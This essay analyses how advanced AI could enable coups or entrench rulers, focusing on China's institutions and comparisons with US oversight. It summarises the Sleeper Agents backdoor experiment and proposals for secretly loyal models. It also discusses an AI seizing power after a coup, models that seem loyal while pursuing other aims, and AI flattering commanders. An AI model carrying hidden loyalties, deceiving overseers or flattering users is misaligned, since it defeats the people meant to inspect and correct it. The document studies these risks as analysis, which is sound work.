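*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the premises about obedience and exclusive access, and describes three features of advanced AI that could help a small group seize power or help a sitting leader escape limits on their power.

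One possibility is open loyalty to a single person. Developers could build military or government systems that obey the head of state in all circumstances, whereas human officers sometimes reject an order as illegal. In China, systems built to obey the chairman of the Central Military Commission would serve Xi Jinping personally. If they were built to obey the Party instead, they would need some way to determine who spoke for it, which could be unclear if Xi died without a successor.

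An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A developer might train a model that seemed neutral but served the developer's chief executive, or an official who had influence over the training. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. The experiment shows that good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence against a secret loyalty, although the researchers planted a simple trigger and did not show that anyone could hide a lasting political loyalty.

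The third feature is exclusive access to the strongest models. A group that had them could use thousands of copies for planning, analysis and hacking, while its opponents had nothing comparable. It would also need fewer human accomplices, which would lower the risk of exposure. If each member of a plot has a 2 percent chance of betraying it, and they decide independently, a plot of fifty people has a 64 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>), compared with about 10 percent for a plot of five.

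Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid AI models from being loyal to individuals, let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. These safeguards require inspectors and institutions that the leader cannot dismiss, and China has almost none.

### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Rulers also need taxpayers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments pay for schools, roads and honest courts largely because productive citizens bring in revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to pay for these things. If AGI did most of the work, revenue would come from a few AI companies and their suppliers, and governments would have little financial reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need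 human officials and soldiers.

But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and each then had one ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

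Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to fear of revolt. Rulers who face a serious threat of revolt spend money on the population to prevent it, as in Oman, whose sultan came to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. Their prediction therefore depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and police. If it could not, a government rich from AI might behave like Oman's.

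The evidence on oil is also disputed. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard story of the resource curse altogether. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) answered in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took the profits that foreign oil companies had kept. If they are right, a state that nationalised an AGI developer would be more exposed to the curse than one that taxed a private industry.

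AI differs most from oil in where the profit comes from. An oil field is valuable because nobody can copy it, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. If several developers published models of similar quality, competition would push the price of using them down towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the largest profits would go to whoever owned the chips and the electricity supply. China's government owns the electricity grid and has large stakes in chipmaking, so it could collect much of this income without owning any AI developers.

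China's government gets little of its revenue directly from wages. According to the finance ministry's figures, personal income tax supplied about 8 percent of tax revenue in 2024, and value-added tax supplied 38 percent. But value-added tax ultimately depends on people having money to spend. Until the state found other revenue, mass unemployment would cost it money and might cause unrest. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will leave authoritarian governments with growing numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. Chinese courts have already ruled against employers who dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs, which suggests that the state still worries about what workers think.

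### Who in China would fear whom

Exclusive access would be valuable to several people and institutions in China, and each would have reason to keep it from the others.

| Possible holder | What exclusive access would add | Who would have most to fear |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's office | Independent analysis of every ministry, and closer surveillance of officials | Other senior leaders, who would lose influence |
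| Ministry of State Security | Much more intelligence on everyone, including the leadership | The leader and the army |
| The armed forces | Planning, cyberattacks and weapons that need fewer soldiers | The leader and the security services |
| A company's founder | First use of the model, and a chance to hide a loyalty in it | All of the above |

Cai Qi runs the Party's General Office, which handles the leader's papers and oversees the leadership's bodyguards. On 6 October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, the head of that office helped two senior leaders arrest Mao's widow and her three main allies in one night, using a small guard unit. If the office could also read every official's messages, it would be a danger to other leaders while Xi was alive and might decide who succeeded him.

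Zhou Yongkang oversaw China's police and state security services until 2012. Victor Shih told Patel that Zhou had been a threat to the whole Party, and that Xi persuaded his predecessor, Hu Jintao, to join him in bringing Zhou down. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison for corruption and leaking state secrets. No security chief has sat on the Politburo Standing Committee since Zhou left it. Giving the state security ministry sole control of AGI would recreate the threat to the Party on a larger scale.

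Chinese officers have been thinking about AGI for some time. In January 2025, the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Military researchers have also built an AI "commander" to run simulated wars but confined it to a laboratory, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. Only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces.

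Xi may want AI to make up for commanders he doesn't trust. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, treats the purges and the drive for military AI as responses to the same distrust. He cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key leadership posts have permanent occupants. He also cites researchers who studied thousands of procurement requests and think the leadership may use AI to compensate for weak officers. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* also suggests that persistent corruption could push the leadership towards AI-enabled command, though it describes such systems as a distant prospect.

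The army's official position is that machines cannot replace commanders. Lim counted *PLA Daily* articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than the paper's coverage of AI as a whole. The Central Military Commission controls the paper, so the articles don't show what officers privately think. But officers have an interest in this position, because a leader who could fight without them could also purge them more freely.

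DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has no soldiers, and the police could detain him within hours. His advantage would be that his staff would know what a new model could do before any official did.

### Central custody or divided control

These fears could prompt the leadership to keep a single guarded copy of the model under central custody and require permission from the top to use it. China has traditionally handled its nuclear weapons similarly, keeping most warheads in central storage, separate from the missiles. Any institution that expected to lose a race for access might support this, since it would rather nobody had the model than see a rival get it.

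The leadership would still need someone to guard a model's weights. Whoever did so could run the model with enough computers, whereas a warhead is useless without a missile. The leadership might therefore divide control. One body could hold the weights, another the data centre and a third the records of use, so that none could act alone. Or several agencies could each have their own model. Authoritarian rulers often divide their armed forces for the same reason. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria maintained parallel forces that could block a coup by the regular army.

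Dividing control among agencies would create more copies of the AI that could leak, and agencies that mistrust each other share less information. Division would also slow down work on urgent problems, and delays would do more harm in a close race with the United States. Xi already gives internet regulation and science policy to different men who both answer to him, so a mixture seems most likely, with one chain of command at the top and agencies monitoring each other below. This would protect Xi from his subordinates but would not protect anyone else from him.

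Either arrangement would have to come early, because exclusive access to the weights would already be lost if the security ministry had used its legal powers to obtain a copy or the developer had published them.

### What would still hold a ruler back

A ruler with AGI would still need other people at first. China has some two million soldiers and roughly as many police, and replacing most of them with robots would take years of manufacturing. Chinese factories had about two million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but industrial robots such as welding arms cannot patrol streets. Data centres also need chips and electricity, and the people who supply them could refuse to. China's shortage of advanced chips makes this a greater constraint than it would be in the United States, though AGI might help to ease it.

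Exclusive access might also be brief. The leading Chinese developers have similar capabilities, so a second company would probably match the first within months. That is too little time to automate an army but enough for a coup, since the arrests of the Gang of Four in October 1976 took only hours. Competition between developers therefore protects better against gradual automation of the state than against a small group of senior officials who act quickly.

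*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that concentrated control of AI could undermine human rights and that the solution is to make AI available to everyone. Open weights would help citizens to some extent, because people who run a model on their own computers can retrain it to give answers that encourage people to question Party rule. Chinese companies are not allowed to let their chatbots give such answers, as Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) notes.

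A citizen with a copy of a model still has far less computing power than the state and does not control a police force. Open weights would do more to equalise power among institutions that already have large data centres, such as ministries, the army and big companies. Open weights would make it harder for one faction to surprise the others, but the public would remain nearly as weak as before.

A ruler might also distrust a system he could not inspect. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because nobody can frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. Developers can retrain a model or switch it off, but the government would first have to notice the disobedience. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that a person who seizes power through AI has to trust it and cannot easily use humans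 to keep it in check. The coup would therefore make it easier for the AI to take power itself.

*PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, has warned of the milder problem that AI may flatter commanders by confirming what they already believe, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy*.

Frightened officers could make this worse. Lim argues that purges encourage officers to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that systems which learn from these reports will repeat the exaggerations and make them look precise. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less vulnerable. The leadership knows about the false reports, since the military commission warned against "fabricated training results" in rules it issued at the end of 2025. Yet in roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, Lim found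 none that connected pressure on officers with bad data for AI. Censorship could explain this, but if officers aren't allowed to discuss the problem in print, they will find it harder to fix.

These obstacles could delay a ruler's independence for years, but he might still try to achieve it if he wrongly believed he had solved the problem of trust.

### Would Chinese control be worse than American control?

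In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) questioned the assumption that AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would be worse than AGI under the US government (USG). Erich Grunewald replied that censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project. He also thought that American voters, judges, journalists and non-profit groups could restrain a bad project or someone who tried to use early AGI to take power.

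Jackson Wagner added that China had far fewer people working on AI safety, and asked where the Chinese equivalents of the leading Western safety organisations were. Mitchell Porter responded with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which counted 11 main research groups in China and nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. These figures show that the field existed in China, but not whether the laboratories acted on its findings.

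China's treatment of its minorities also counts against it. Wagner cited the police state in Xinjiang, which he considered more severe than anything the United States had done to its own citizens. If AGI allowed a government to stay in power indefinitely, that government's mistakes could become permanent, and a society that permits open argument is more likely to notice them.

The main counterargument is that American checks on power might not survive AGI either. A commenter called sanyer wrote that whichever group controlled a superintelligent system would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its country, which would undermine the checks that democracy depends on. The outcome would then depend more on the character of the people in charge than on the country's constitution.

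The strength of these checks depends on how quickly AGI confers power. If it conferred overwhelming power within days, a court could do little. If the advantage built up over a year or two, judges, state governments and Congress would have time to act, and employees could warn the public. Even then, the checks would be weaker in practice than in law, because a company may give in before any court rules, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

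If an American company controlled AGI, the dangers would be different. A chief executive has no army or police, and courts and regulators can constrain him. But voters cannot remove him, and he would be well placed to secretly train a model to serve his interests. Davidson and colleagues treat the heads of AI companies as potential coup leaders, alongside presidents and generals.

Some commenters thought China would share the gains more fairly. One, sammyboiz, contrasted American inequality with a Chinese state that kept its capitalists under control. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", but in a 2021 speech about it he warned against "welfarism" that rewards the lazy. His government has been reluctant to give money directly to households, so its record gives little reason to think it would hand out the proceeds of AGI.

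A stronger point in China's favour is that a government that tolerates no rival, whatever its motives, might be quicker to stop AI that escapes human control. Shih thinks the Party wants people in every agency and company who can shut AI down, whereas American companies have strong commercial reasons to continue and powerful allies in Washington. This advantage would come from the same determination to keep power that makes the Party a bad master of obedient AI.

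The reply is that subordinates hide bad news from such governments. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. Three days later they sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The state acted very quickly once its leaders decided to, but by then the virus had been spreading for weeks.

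If the same pattern held for AI, China would be good at stopping an obvious threat, such as a chatbot that produced banned political material. It would be worse at catching a model that seemed loyal and useful while it pursued other aims, because an engineer who suspected this would have to tell superiors who had staked their careers on the project. An American engineer could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, at some personal risk. That advantage would last only as long as people outside the project had the power to act on what they heard.
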